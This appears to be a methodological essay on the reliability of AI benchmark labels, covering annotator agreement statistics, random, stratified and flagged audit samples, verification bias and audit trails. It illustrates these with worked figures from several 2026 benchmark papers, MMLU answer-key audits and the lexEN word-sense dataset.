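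In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a paper on tracking AI harms through social media commentary, two annotators checked the stages of an automated pipeline and judged most of its outputs correct. Kappa was 0.000 wherever one annotator had chosen the dominant category every time, because $P_o$ and $P_e$ then both equal the other annotator's rate of choosing that category. The paper also reports raw agreement and AC1, and concludes from them that reliability was strong. That may be true for the common category, but an annotator who never chose the rare category provides no evidence about reliability on it.

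The benchmark *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses 959 main questions to test whether misleading context pulls models towards a wrong answer. Six annotators audited 150 of these items, with two annotators per item. Each annotator answered three yes/no questions about whether the item's texts followed the intended design. Both annotators answered yes to all three questions for 149 of the 150 items, a raw agreement of 99.3%. Wang and colleagues report only raw agreement because alpha is unstable when nearly every judgment is yes.

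The published counts support this. The first criterion received 299 yes labels and one no. The observed disagreement is 1 item in 150, and the expected disagreement $D_e$ from one no among 300 labels is also 1/150, so alpha is exactly zero. On the second criterion every label was yes, so $D_e$ is zero and alpha is undefined.

Still, the 99.3% is stronger evidence that the items look right than that the annotators would notice a wrong one. The audit found one fault, a question about Jamie Elliott whose supporting text was about a James Harry Elliott. One annotator objected to it, the other passed it, and a third confirmed the objection. All of them could see the intended answer and were told to take the source facts as correct, so the audit did not test whether the answers were true.

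### Intervals and the number of items

TerraBench (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 403 tasks in which AI agents answer Earth-science questions using climate data, satellite images and simulators. To check agreement, two annotators independently accepted or rejected the worked solutions to 50 items. They agreed on 44 (88%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.694.

Nguyen and colleagues don't print the table of counts, but it can be recovered here because only one set of whole numbers fits: 34 shared verdicts of one kind, 10 of the other, and six disagreements, all in the same direction. So the same annotator was stricter every time the two differed, which neither the 88% nor the 0.694 shows. This looks more like different thresholds for acceptance than random slips, and a more precise rubric might fix it.

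Fifty items also leave a lot of room for luck. A common approximation to the standard error of kappa is

$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is now the number of items. For TerraBench this is about 0.12, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.92. On the verbal scale behind phrases like "substantial agreement", that stretches from moderate to almost perfect. The main text of the paper takes the 0.694 as confirming that the manual verification is reliable. The appendix is more careful, and grants that the check does not replace a second annotation of all 403 tasks. The check also concerns the decision to accept a solution as a whole, so it gives no separate agreement figure for the numerical answers against which TerraBench scores models.

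*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) is a good model for reporting agreement, though it comes from outside AI benchmarking. Three coders labelled articles, and each pair labelled 40 articles in common. For each pair, the paper gives the number of articles, raw agreement, kappa with its interval, and AC1. Kappa was 0.90 for one pair (interval 0.74 to 1.00), 0.83 for another (0.62 to 1.00) and 0.47 for the third (0.16 to 0.73). The pooled kappa of 0.74 alone would have hidden the third pair's lower agreement, and without the interval a reader might read too much into the 0.47.

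These figures describe the annotators' labels before adjudication. Once two annotators settle a disagreement through discussion, they share one label and their agreement on that item is perfect. A coefficient computed after adjudication would therefore mostly reflect those discussions.

### Why agreement on one slice does not vouch for another

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, study whether AI agents act on information that has no authority over the decision. For example, the prompt of an agent about to email a contract may contain the user's request, a trusted directory entry, an outdated address and a stranger's note. For each decision, such as the choice of recipient, every piece of context is labelled valid if it has authority and supports the right choice, invalid if it lacks authority and points to a rival choice,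 and otherwise neutral or excluded.

The author team assigned all 10,800 labels and chose not to offer their own agreement as evidence of reliability. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training relabelled 2,400 of them without seeing the original labels or one another's. Fleiss's kappa before adjudication was 0.608. All three annotators chose the same label in 1,611 cases and two of the three in 783, and the author team settled the remaining six. Liao and colleagues report the unanimous share, 67.1%, as the raw agreement. The share of agreeing pairs of annotators, which is used in Fleiss's kappa, is 78.0%, so raw agreement among three annotators should be reported with the method used to calculate it.

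The outside consensus matched the original labels in 78.9% of cases. The breakdown by slice is more interesting:

| Slice | Labels redone | Fleiss's kappa among the outside annotators | Match with the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAudit (tasks written by the team) | 1,200 | 0.567 | 83.6% |
| Tau2Audit (retail and airline tasks) | 600 | 0.611 | 75.0% |
| BFCLAudit (function-calling examples) | 600 | 0.681 | 73.3% |
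| All | 2,400 | 0.608 | 78.9% |

The outside annotators agreed with one another most, as measured by kappa, on BFCLAudit. They also differed most from the benchmark's labels on that slice, where their consensus changes more than a quarter of the labels. High kappa among the annotators therefore doesn't show that a slice's original labels are trustworthy.

The primary analyses still use the original labels. Liao and colleagues call the 78.9% descriptive and not an estimate of accuracy, which is fair because the outsiders could be wrong. They reran one family of results with the consensus labels and found the same pattern, but they did not rerun the experiments whose prompts they had built from the original labels. How much those results depend on the disputed fifth of the labels is therefore unknown.

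Agreement varies between slices because some material is harder, the guidelines fit some sources better than others, and a different mix of categories changes $P_e$ even if the annotators are equally careful. MisleadQA's human audit did not cover its supplement of 25 questions. During construction, screening and later review had removed 75 of the supplement's 100 candidates, compared with 41 of 1,000 for the main questions. Given that difference, the 99.3% from the main questions would be a poor guess for the supplement.

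### Who agrees with whom

Papers use "agreement" for comparisons between different kinds of parties. Most readers assume it means agreement between two people who labeled independently from the same guidelines. When that agreement is high, it supports the claim that other people with similar training could reproduce the labels.

Agreement between a person and a model measures how well one can substitute for the other. If a model made the benchmark's reference labels, as in the part of CausalVerify that one annotator spot-checked, this agreement is a check on the labels. If the person made them, it is the model's test score. Either way, it doesn't show whether a second person would agree with the first.

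A person can also label the same items twice. The DeepFact experts did this a month apart and confirmed 92.7% of their own verdicts. This is evidence that their labels are stable, but not that they are correct, because someone who misread the guidelines the same way both times would score 100%.

Agreement between models is the cheapest to collect and the easiest to overrate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and compared the verdicts with human annotations. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

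$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18,$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item.

Some papers mix these comparisons in one coefficient. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) treats one human screener and three passes of a model as four raters and computes Fleiss's kappa over them. Three of the six pairs of raters compare the model with itself, so a model that always repeated its answers would produce perfect agreement in half the pairs, however badly it matched the human. The paper also gives Cohen's kappa for the human against each pass, which is a better measure of how well the model matches the human.

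### Annotators share blind spots

Two annotators can agree on a label and both be wrong, as probably happened with some of the labels that Ibrahim and colleagues revised. James points out that oversimplified guidelines can also produce high agreement.

The objection is correct, but it applies much more to high agreement than to low agreement. If an item has a single right answer and two annotators disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on a share $d$ of the items, their average error rate is at least $d/2$. The TerraBench annotators disagreed on 12% of the 50 solutions, so their average error rate was at least 6% if each solution had a single correct verdict. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, because two annotators could agree on every item and be wrong on all of them. If a question has several defensible answers, the lower limit doesn't hold either,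 and disagreement may reflect the question rather than an annotator's error.

Agreement between annotators can reveal unreliable labels, but it can't show that labels are correct. Showing correctness requires evidence from outside the group of annotators, such as items with known answers or a comparison with an external reference.

### One label on more items

A team that can afford a fixed number of labels can collect $m$ labels per item and take the majority, or label $m$ times as many items once. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two classifiers.

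The intuition comes from comparing signal with noise. Let $q$ be the probability that a single label is correct and $\epsilon$ the true difference in accuracy. If errors are independent, the expected difference on the test set is $(2q-1)\epsilon$, because wrong labels shrink it. A majority of three labels is correct more often, and this increases the expected difference by a factor of

$$1 + 2q(1-q),$$

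which is never more than 1.5. Tripling the number of items improves the ratio of signal to noise by $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. More items win. This comparison rests on bounds that may be loose, so the actual proof uses Cramér's theorem, a result about the probability of rare outcomes in large samples. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets, and a numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception.

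The theorem has conditions, and several of them matter for AI benchmarks:

- There are two possible answers. The case of several categories is still open.
- Each label is more likely right than wrong, and annotators err independently. A blind spot shared by most of them has no place in the model.
- Label errors do not favour the weaker classifier. That could fail if a model drafted the labels and a close relative of it is among the contestants.
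- A new item costs next to nothing before labelling. On TerraBench, human review kept only 50.9% of the proposed questions, and 74.4% of the finished ones had needed more than one run, so a new task must cost far more than another look at an old one.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) provides empirical support where the conditions roughly hold. It found that rankings were more stable when each of $n$ documents received one rating than when each of $n/2$ documents received two.

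In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Dorner and Hardt. They simulated comparisons between models using data on toxicity, chatbot safety and similar judgments, and the smallest budget that gave reliable results almost always had more than ten ratings per item. But they looked for the best result across several metrics, some of which compare a model's responses with the full spread of human responses. If 55% of people find one comment toxic and 95% find another toxic, a majority label treats the two alike, and only repeated ratings can show the difference. The disagreement is mostly about what the benchmark should measure, since Dorner and Hardt assume that the target is the majority's answer.

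Even where one label per item is the best way to rank models, a paper that collects only one cannot report agreement, list contested items or estimate $q$ from the labels. Without $q$, the scores are hard to interpret. With two categories, independent errors and labels that are 90% correct, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% scores $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 86\%$, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%. The ranking is unchanged, but the scores are 9 and 8 points too low, and single labels alone can't be used to correct them.

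Dorner and Hardt make an exception for cases where the accuracy itself matters more than the ranking. They also advise collecting several labels on a small pilot sample, to find ambiguities in the task before labelling at scale. For a benchmark assembled from several sources, that means running a pilot in each subset and keeping the individual labels and annotator identifiers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that public benchmarks often omit those identifiers, and without them nobody can tell whether disagreements came from the items or from one unusually strict annotator.

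## Which items were checked: random, stratified and flagged samples

Auditors rarely examine every label in a benchmark, and their findings apply only to the set of items they sampled from. If the pharmacy team checks a random 60 of the 500 questions it inherited, the result applies to those 500 but not to the rest of the benchmark.

*Who Should Verify?* (2026), a study of how well models review one another's answers, used 2,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. It included only questions that between 10% and 85% of a panel of 79 models had answered correctly. The paper warns that this selection favours disagreement and that its accuracies "describe this subset".

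| Design | How the auditors choose items | What error rate the audit can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Every item in the slice has the same chance | The slice's |
| Stratified sample | A separate random draw from each slice or category | Each slice's, and the whole benchmark's after weighting |
| Flagged sample | Something made the label look suspect | The flagged items' only, plus a minimum for the benchmark |

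### Random samples and their intervals

If auditors check $n$ random items and find $k$ wrong labels, the estimated label error rate is $\hat e = k/n$. An interval shows how far luck in the draw could have moved that estimate. A common choice is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat e + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Three wrong labels in 30 give an estimate of 10% and an interval from 3.5% to 25.6%. Six in 60 give the same estimate and an interval from 4.7% to 20.1%, which is still wide.

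Many audits find no errors at all, and then a simpler calculation works. With a true error rate of $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ items is $(1-e)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

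| Items checked, none wrong | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Even if a check of 30 inherited pharmacy questions finds no errors, around 45 of the 500 answer keys could still be wrong. That is too many for a benchmark on which the best models miss only 5% of the questions.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), which maps what language models know and don't know, reports a check of its own reference answers against the source text. The check found no contradictions, and the paper gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the rate of contradicted answers, which takes about 1,500 checks. In another 12.1% of cases, the sentence extracted from the source did not fully determine the answer. The paper attributes this to the extraction rather than the answers. That explanation is plausible, but the 0.2% limit covers all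 the answers only if it is correct.

These intervals account only for chance in which items were drawn. They assume that the auditor judges each item correctly, which is unsafe, as the DeepFact experts' results on known-answer claims showed. The intervals also assume that nobody steered the selection. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) guards against steering by choosing its items with a fixed hash rule, which turns each question's record into an effectively arbitrary number. It fixed the selection before comparing any new answers with the stored keys. Anyone with the questions and the rule can repeat such a selection and confirm that nobody swapped an awkward item for an easy one.

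### Stratified samples

That paper took 20 questions from each of its collections of documents, which makes the sample stratified. Stratifying guarantees that every slice gets some checks, and it lets auditors spend more effort where they expect trouble. To combine the results, they weight each slice's error rate $\hat e_h$ by its share of the benchmark:

$$\hat e = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat e_h,$$

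where $N_h$ is the number of items in slice $h$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose the pharmacy team finds 6 wrong keys in 60 inherited questions and none in a sample of 30 from the 300 questions that a second pharmacist had reviewed. The remaining 200 need no sample, because two outside pharmacists examined all of them and corrected the errors. If those corrections were right, the estimate for the benchmark is $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 0\% + 0.2 \times 0\% = 5\%$. Dividing 6 by 90 would give 6.7%, which is too high because the team checked inherited questions at a higher rate than the others.

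The separate rates are often more useful than the combined one. For MMLU-Redux, reviewers re-examined 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They found errors of some kind in 57% of the virology questions, while *From Small to Large* cites an estimate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole. A simple random sample of 100 questions from all of MMLU would have included very few on virology and could easily have missed the problem.

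Checking 20 or 30 items per slice can reveal a failure as severe as that one, but not much else. If a check of 20 items finds no errors, the upper confidence limit on the slice's error rate is still about 14%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole slice

A team can also use a random sample to decide whether to keep a subset at all. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProofVerifier* for labels used to train models rather than test them. To build a large collection of mathematical proofs labelled correct or incorrect, they gathered a total of five verdicts on each proof from three language models and kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts matched.

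The team then grouped the proofs by the source of the problem, the prompting method and the model that wrote the proof, because proofs produced in the same way tend to have similar faults. People checked a larger sample from each group in each round, rising from about 0.5% of the proofs in the first round to 2.5% in the third, with a minimum of 30 proofs. Their verdicts had to match the models' at least 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. The team discarded every group that fell below the threshold in any round, which left 18 of the 30. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 for labelling the whole training set by hand.

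With 30 proofs, the 90% bar means at least 27 matches. A slice whose true agreement is only 80% clears it with probability

$$\sum_{j=27}^{30}\binom{30}{j}\,0.8^{\,j}\,0.2^{\,30-j}\approx 0.12.$$

About one such slice in eight would therefore pass the last threshold, or slightly fewer once the earlier thresholds are counted. A slice with a true agreement of exactly 90% would fail about 35% of the time. The check is probably even less reliable than these figures suggest, because Yang and colleagues sampled problems and then collected the proofs written for them. A set of 30 proofs may therefore come from only a few problems and share the same difficulties.

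They give a matching figure of 90% confidence that agreement is above 79.1% for a slice that only just passes. They consider this acceptable for large-scale training, but it would not be for a benchmark where scores are near the top of the scale.

The 18 accepted slices averaged 94.3% agreement, which is probably a slight overestimate. The same checks were used to select the slices, so a slice was more likely to be accepted if its sample happened to show higher agreement than the slice as a whole. Checking a fresh sample from the accepted slices would remove this bias.

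### Why flagged samples look worse than the benchmark

Checking random items finds few errors for the time spent when most labels are right. Auditors who want to repair a benchmark usually start with a *flagged sample* of items whose labels look suspect, often because several models gave different answers. They find more errors per hour this way, but the share of bad labels is much higher in the flagged sample than in the whole benchmark.

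*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measures the gap on VQA v2, a set of questions about images. Ten people answered every question, so the paper can count disputed answers across the whole set, not only among suspicious items. Under its stricter definition, an official answer is disputed if at most three of the ten people gave it. The official answer is disputed for 13% of all questions, but for 53% of the questions that every model failed. One official answer in the failed group was "photoshop", which only one of the ten people had given.

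The gap also depends on the type of question. Under the paper's looser definition, almost no yes/no questions have a disputed answer, even among those that all models failed (1%). For questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, the share rises from 34% overall to 79% among those that all models failed. But questions that models fail are not always more likely to have bad labels. AdVQA consists of questions kept because they had fooled models, and its answers are less often contested than those of VQA v2.

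Flagging can also make a check sound more complete than it was. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, states that its authors verified all multiple-choice keys "against model consensus responses". They compared every key with the models' answers, but a person reviewed only the questions where at most one model matched the key. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the two other exams with such questions. The reviewer would not have seen a wrong key that two or more models matched.

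### 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on an audit in which Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder checked flagged questions. Their preprint, dated 1 December 2026, compares the answers of twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key.

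MMLU-Redux had already identified wrong keys in 34 of the 69 disputed questions. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer for the other. One of the 69 questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The keyed answer is that both fall, but the models all answered that net exports fall and GDP does not change.

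Of the 69 questions on which twelve models unanimously rejected the key, 63 (91%) had wrong keys. The 91% is not an error rate for MMLU. The 63 wrong keys make up 1.2% of all 5,406 questions, which is a minimum error rate because the other 5,337 questions may also have wrong keys.

The comparison included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the models' answers unanimously contradicted only 34 of them. An audit based on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%. Adding these to the 63 gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1%.

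The overlap between the two reviews allows a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by catching two samples and seeing how many animals appear in both. If unanimity catches 34 of every 85 wrong keys, and it caught 63, the total is about

$$63 \times \frac{85}{34} \approx 158,$$

or 2.9% of the 5,406 questions. This calculation assumes that the keys the MMLU-Redux reviewers caught were no easier for the models to catch than other wrong keys. If both methods tend to find the same obvious errors, the true total is higher. The 6.49% estimate for MMLU is not directly comparable, since it also counts unclear questions.

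Requiring all twelve models to agree is a strict condition, which explains both results. If all twelve give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is very likely wrong. But a question with a faulty key stays off the list if even one model gives the faulty answer, which it may have memorised because MMLU is public. *From Small to Large* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in a hidden MMLU answer option word for word 57% of the time.

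The method worked very well for finding errors to fix. At an error rate of 2.9%, auditors would have to read about 2,200 randomly chosen questions to find 63 wrong keys.

### A flagged audit with a random group

The audit in *From Small to Large* covered 612 medical answer keys, drawn from two flagged groups and one random sample. The paper tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks. The auditor then examined all 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, all 107 that every model missed, and a random 60 of the 1,448 that every model answered correctly.

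| Group | Keys audited | Objections that stood | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Question ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| Missed by all twelve | 107 | 65 (61%) | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Solved by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random group is a control. The auditor received all 612 questions in shuffled order, without group labels or model answers, so an auditor that objected to everything would have objected to the random group too. It raised no objections to the 60 keys in that group, which makes the 61% objection rate among questions that every model missed more credible. However, only 25 of the 125 objections concern a key that is wrong or outdated. The other 100 concern questions that are ambiguous or have more than one good answer.

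The control is weaker evidence about the label error rate of the solved questions. By the rule of three, up to about 5% of the 1,448 questions, or roughly 70, could still have faults that this auditor would have noticed. The auditor was itself a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and if twelve models agree with a wrong key, a thirteenth probably will too. A clinician's review of the same 60 questions would be much better evidence.

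The audit's three groups account for 2,000 of the 3,076 questions, so the other 1,076 had no chance of selection. These include any question on which all four leading models disagreed with the key but a weaker model matched it, and those seem well worth checking. The 125 faults amount to 4.1% of all the questions, but this is a minimum, and estimating the overall rate would require a sample from the other 1,076.

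Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The order of the twelve models stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83% now differed, with V4 Flash at 89.87% and V4 Pro at 89.56%. These percentages imply that V4 Pro had matched the published key on 28 of the removed questions and V4 Flash on 19. Removing the 65 questions that every model had missed could not affect the order, because they had lowered all the scores by the same amount.

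### When models make the same mistake

Flagging by consensus works best if models that misread a question choose different wrong answers, because a shared wrong answer would then point to a bad label. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested this on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two of their three models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the answers across questions, the figure fell to 26% to 27%.

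Part of this overlap may come from bad labels, which make right answers count as wrong. But the same tendency appears in other tasks. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), when one model was wrong on an MMLU question, another gave the same wrong answer 44% of the time. A second answer sampled from the same model repeated the mistake 72% of the time. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two judges from different model families were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

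When two models tend to choose the same wrong answers, flagging questions by their agreement catches more sound keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and a checker flags each question on which two models agree on an answer other than the key. Suppose also that both models answer those 30 questions correctly, so all 30 are flagged, and that both are wrong on the same 97 of the 970 questions with sound keys. If they choose the same wrong option on a third of those 97, as they would by picking wrong options at random, the checker also flags 32 sound keys, and about half of the flags are real errors. If they choose the same wrong option on 70%, the checker flags 68 sound keys, and fewer than a third of the flags are real errors.

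A wrong key also gets no flag when the models make the same mistake. Adding more models helps less than their number suggests, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Degtiarev and colleagues flagged 134 MMStar questions on which every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and that option was not the reference label. They call these questions candidates until people have reviewed them. The candidates make up 14.4% of the questions about fine visual detail, compared with 4.4% to 6.8% in mathematics and reasoning. Either the labels for fine detail are worse or the models misread small details in the same way, and the models' answers can't show which. An earlier version of the software copied reference labels into the models' answers, which hid all but 12 of the 134 conflicts.

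### Closer scrutiny for the questions that models failed

Auditors who examine every item may still examine some more closely than others. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) audited a benchmark of Spanish-language questions, mostly about Mexican financial regulation. For 135 questions, a search tool had found official text that looked relevant. AI agents checked whether this text contained the facts needed for the reference answer.

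Two models both failed the same 16 of the 135 questions. Each of these 16 got a dedicated agent, and a second agent tried to refute every proposed label change. The other 119 got a less thorough check, with a second agent used only when the first judged the text insufficient. The agents found a defect in all 16 failed questions: in 13 the text lacked the facts, one had an outdated reference answer, and two were so badly constructed that the team set them aside for human review. Among the other 119, the agents judged the text insufficient for 22, or 18%.

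Defects are probably more common among questions that both models failed, but the difference in scrutiny and the information given to the agents could also produce part of the gap. Each agent saw the models' answers and whether they had passed, so it could know that a model had failed before deciding whether the text had caused the failure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that both choices may have encouraged the agents to find the text lacking where models had failed.

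The second checks were also uneven. When an agent in the sweep judged the text insufficient, another agent looked for support that the first had missed. When an agent judged the text sufficient, a program confirmed only that its quotations appeared in the text. An accurate quotation may not support the answer, so wrong judgments that the text was sufficient were harder to catch.

After the audit, 98 questions with sufficient text remained, and the accuracy of both models rose from 85.9% to 100%. Hu and colleagues point out that models answered 95 to 98 of these questions correctly with the text, but only 16 to 36 without it. This is good evidence that the text for these questions was useful, but it doesn't show that the audit was right to exclude the others. A second audit by agents who could not see the models' results would test the exclusions, but Hu and colleagues did not run one.

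### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. To evaluate a screening test, they compare its results with a definitive examination such as a biopsy. Most patients who test positive have the biopsy, but few who test negative do, so many of the cases the test missed go uncounted. The test then appears to detect more disease than it does. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983.

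In a benchmark audit, the flag is the screening test, a wrong label is the disease, and an expert's examination is the biopsy. Suppose a screen flags 40 of 1,000 items. Experts check all 40, along with 160 random items from the rest:

| | Items | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 960 | 160 | 3 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 15 | 30 |

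Pooling the checked items would give an error rate of 15 in 200, or 7.5%, and suggest that the screen caught 12 of 15 errors, or 80%. Both figures are misleading, because the experts checked every flagged item but only one in six of the others. The correction scales each group back up to its real size. With $W$ for a wrong label and $F$ for a flag, the share of wrong labels that the screen catches is

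$$P(F \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(W \mid F)\,P(F) + P(W \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)} = \frac{0.30 \times 0.04}{0.30 \times 0.04 + 0.01875 \times 0.96} = 0.40.$$

So the screen flagged 40% of the errors, and the label error rate is 3%. If the experts had checked only flagged items, $P(W \mid \text{not } F)$ would be unknown and no correction would be possible.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) shows that a screen can agree closely with human judges and still miss most of the faulty items. It studies BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. When asked to choose between the two sentences, model validators agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs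 with a problem, while a single human judge found 47%. Most of the labels are fine, so a validator can reach high agreement by siding with the label almost every time.

The correction is valid only if an item's chance of being checked depends solely on its flag and other recorded features, such as its slice. If the experts had picked unflagged items that looked odd to them, 3 in 160 would be too high an estimate of the error rate in the rest. Random selection avoids this, but with so small a sample the 95% interval is still wide, from 0.6% to 5.4%, or between 6 and 52 wrong labels among the 960 unflagged items. All of the sampling uncertainty comes from that group, so further checks should go to random unflagged items.

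## Audit trails: the record behind a label, followed through one benchmark

A label error rate describes a group of labels. A reader who doubts one particular label needs its audit trail.

Suppose the pharmacy benchmark gives B as the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and a reader thinks the answer is C. If the file shows that one pharmacist chose B and the other C, and that a third settled on B because of a 2019 guideline, the reader can look up the guideline and object that a newer one has replaced it.

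### What a trail has to hold

| Entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Item identifier and source version | Find the exact text that the label belongs to |
| Each reviewer's own choice | Recount the votes, measure agreement, or leave a reviewer out |
| What each reviewer could see | Judge whether the old label or a model's suggestion may have swayed the choice |
| Evidence or a written reason | Contest the label on its merits |
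| Decision rule | Derive the label from the choices, or try a different rule |
| Dates | Check that the rule came before the votes, and whether a model under test already existed |
| Name, version and prompt of any model that took part | Rerun the model's part, and look for its relatives among the models under test |
| Old label beside the new one | Score the same predictions under either key |
| File hash | Confirm that two people are using the same file |

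A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so when a paper prints the hash of its label file, readers can check whether they have the version that produced its scores, though not whether the labels are correct.

A reader can reconstruct a label from the recorded choices and the rule applied to them, but usually also needs the reasons for those choices to contest it. To rescore a model, the reader also needs the model's stored answers, which come from the evaluation rather than the labelling.

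### How lexEN came to have two kinds of label

Few benchmarks keep nearly all of these entries, but lexEN does. Philippov, Salman and colleagues built it in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026). The task is to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. The senses come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that divides meanings very finely.

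lexEN's labels come from several older test sets that Raganato and colleagues merged into one benchmark in 2017. Maru and colleagues published a corrected version in 2022, and lexEN adds a further round of corrections to that version's 4,917 items.

Experts reviewed only the items flagged by a panel of models. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and an item was flagged if at least six of them rejected the existing label. Two other systems only graded how strongly the rejecting answers converged on one alternative. The threshold of six flagged 363 items. A threshold of five would have added 59, and a threshold of one would have flagged 867 in total.

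Three professional lexicographers, identified in the dataset as RF, PW and PH, then reviewed all 363 items separately. For each item, they chose the best sense from WordNet's list or said they could not answer. When they could not answer, they also recorded whether no sense fitted, the list was inadequate, or the source sentence was defective.

Philippov and colleagues had set the decision rule in advance. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, that sense became the label. If at least two could not answer, or no two agreed on a sense, the item was dropped from the benchmark.

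| What happened | Items |
|---|---|
| All three lexicographers chose the same sense | 124 |
| Two of the three chose the same sense | 183 |
| Removed because at least two could not answer | 27 |
| Removed because no two agreed on a sense | 29 |
| Never reviewed, 2022 label kept | 4,554 |

Of the 307 reviewed items that remained in the benchmark, 211 got a new label and 96 kept the old one. The 56 removed items included a sentence wishing that political leaders were "mute". WordNet's only sense for the adjective is being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness, and all three lexicographers declined to choose it.

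The finished benchmark therefore has 4,861 items in two subsets. For the 307 reviewed items, a reader can examine three expert choices. The other 4,554 items, or 94%, have inherited labels, so their audit trail depends on whatever Maru and colleagues recorded in 2022.

### The label for "week"

One of the 211 changed labels belongs to the word "week" in a sentence about "verbal fireworks that have dominated the talks for the past week". A stranger could reconstruct it as follows:

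1. The item's identifier, `semeval2013.d000.s011.t003`, leads to the document, sentence and target word in the SemEval 2013 test set.
2. The 2022 key gives the old label, the WordNet sense "a period of seven consecutive days starting on Sunday".
3. The flagging record contains the panel's objections and the senses its members preferred.
4. The review record contains the choices of RF, PW and PH, who all picked "any period of seven consecutive days".
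5. The rule requires two matching choices and there are three, so the general sense becomes the label.
6. The hash of the dataset file confirms that this is the version on which the published scores rest.

It is hard to object to the result, since nothing in the sentence suggests that the seven days began on a Sunday.

Other corrections depend on an argument. One sentence describes church bells "calling the faithful to evensong", and its label changed from the sense for calling a meeting to the sense for ordering or asking someone to come. PH explains in a comment that the new sense takes a human object, whereas the object of the old sense is a meeting. A reader who disagrees can respond to that argument directly. But comments were optional, so some labels are supported only by votes.

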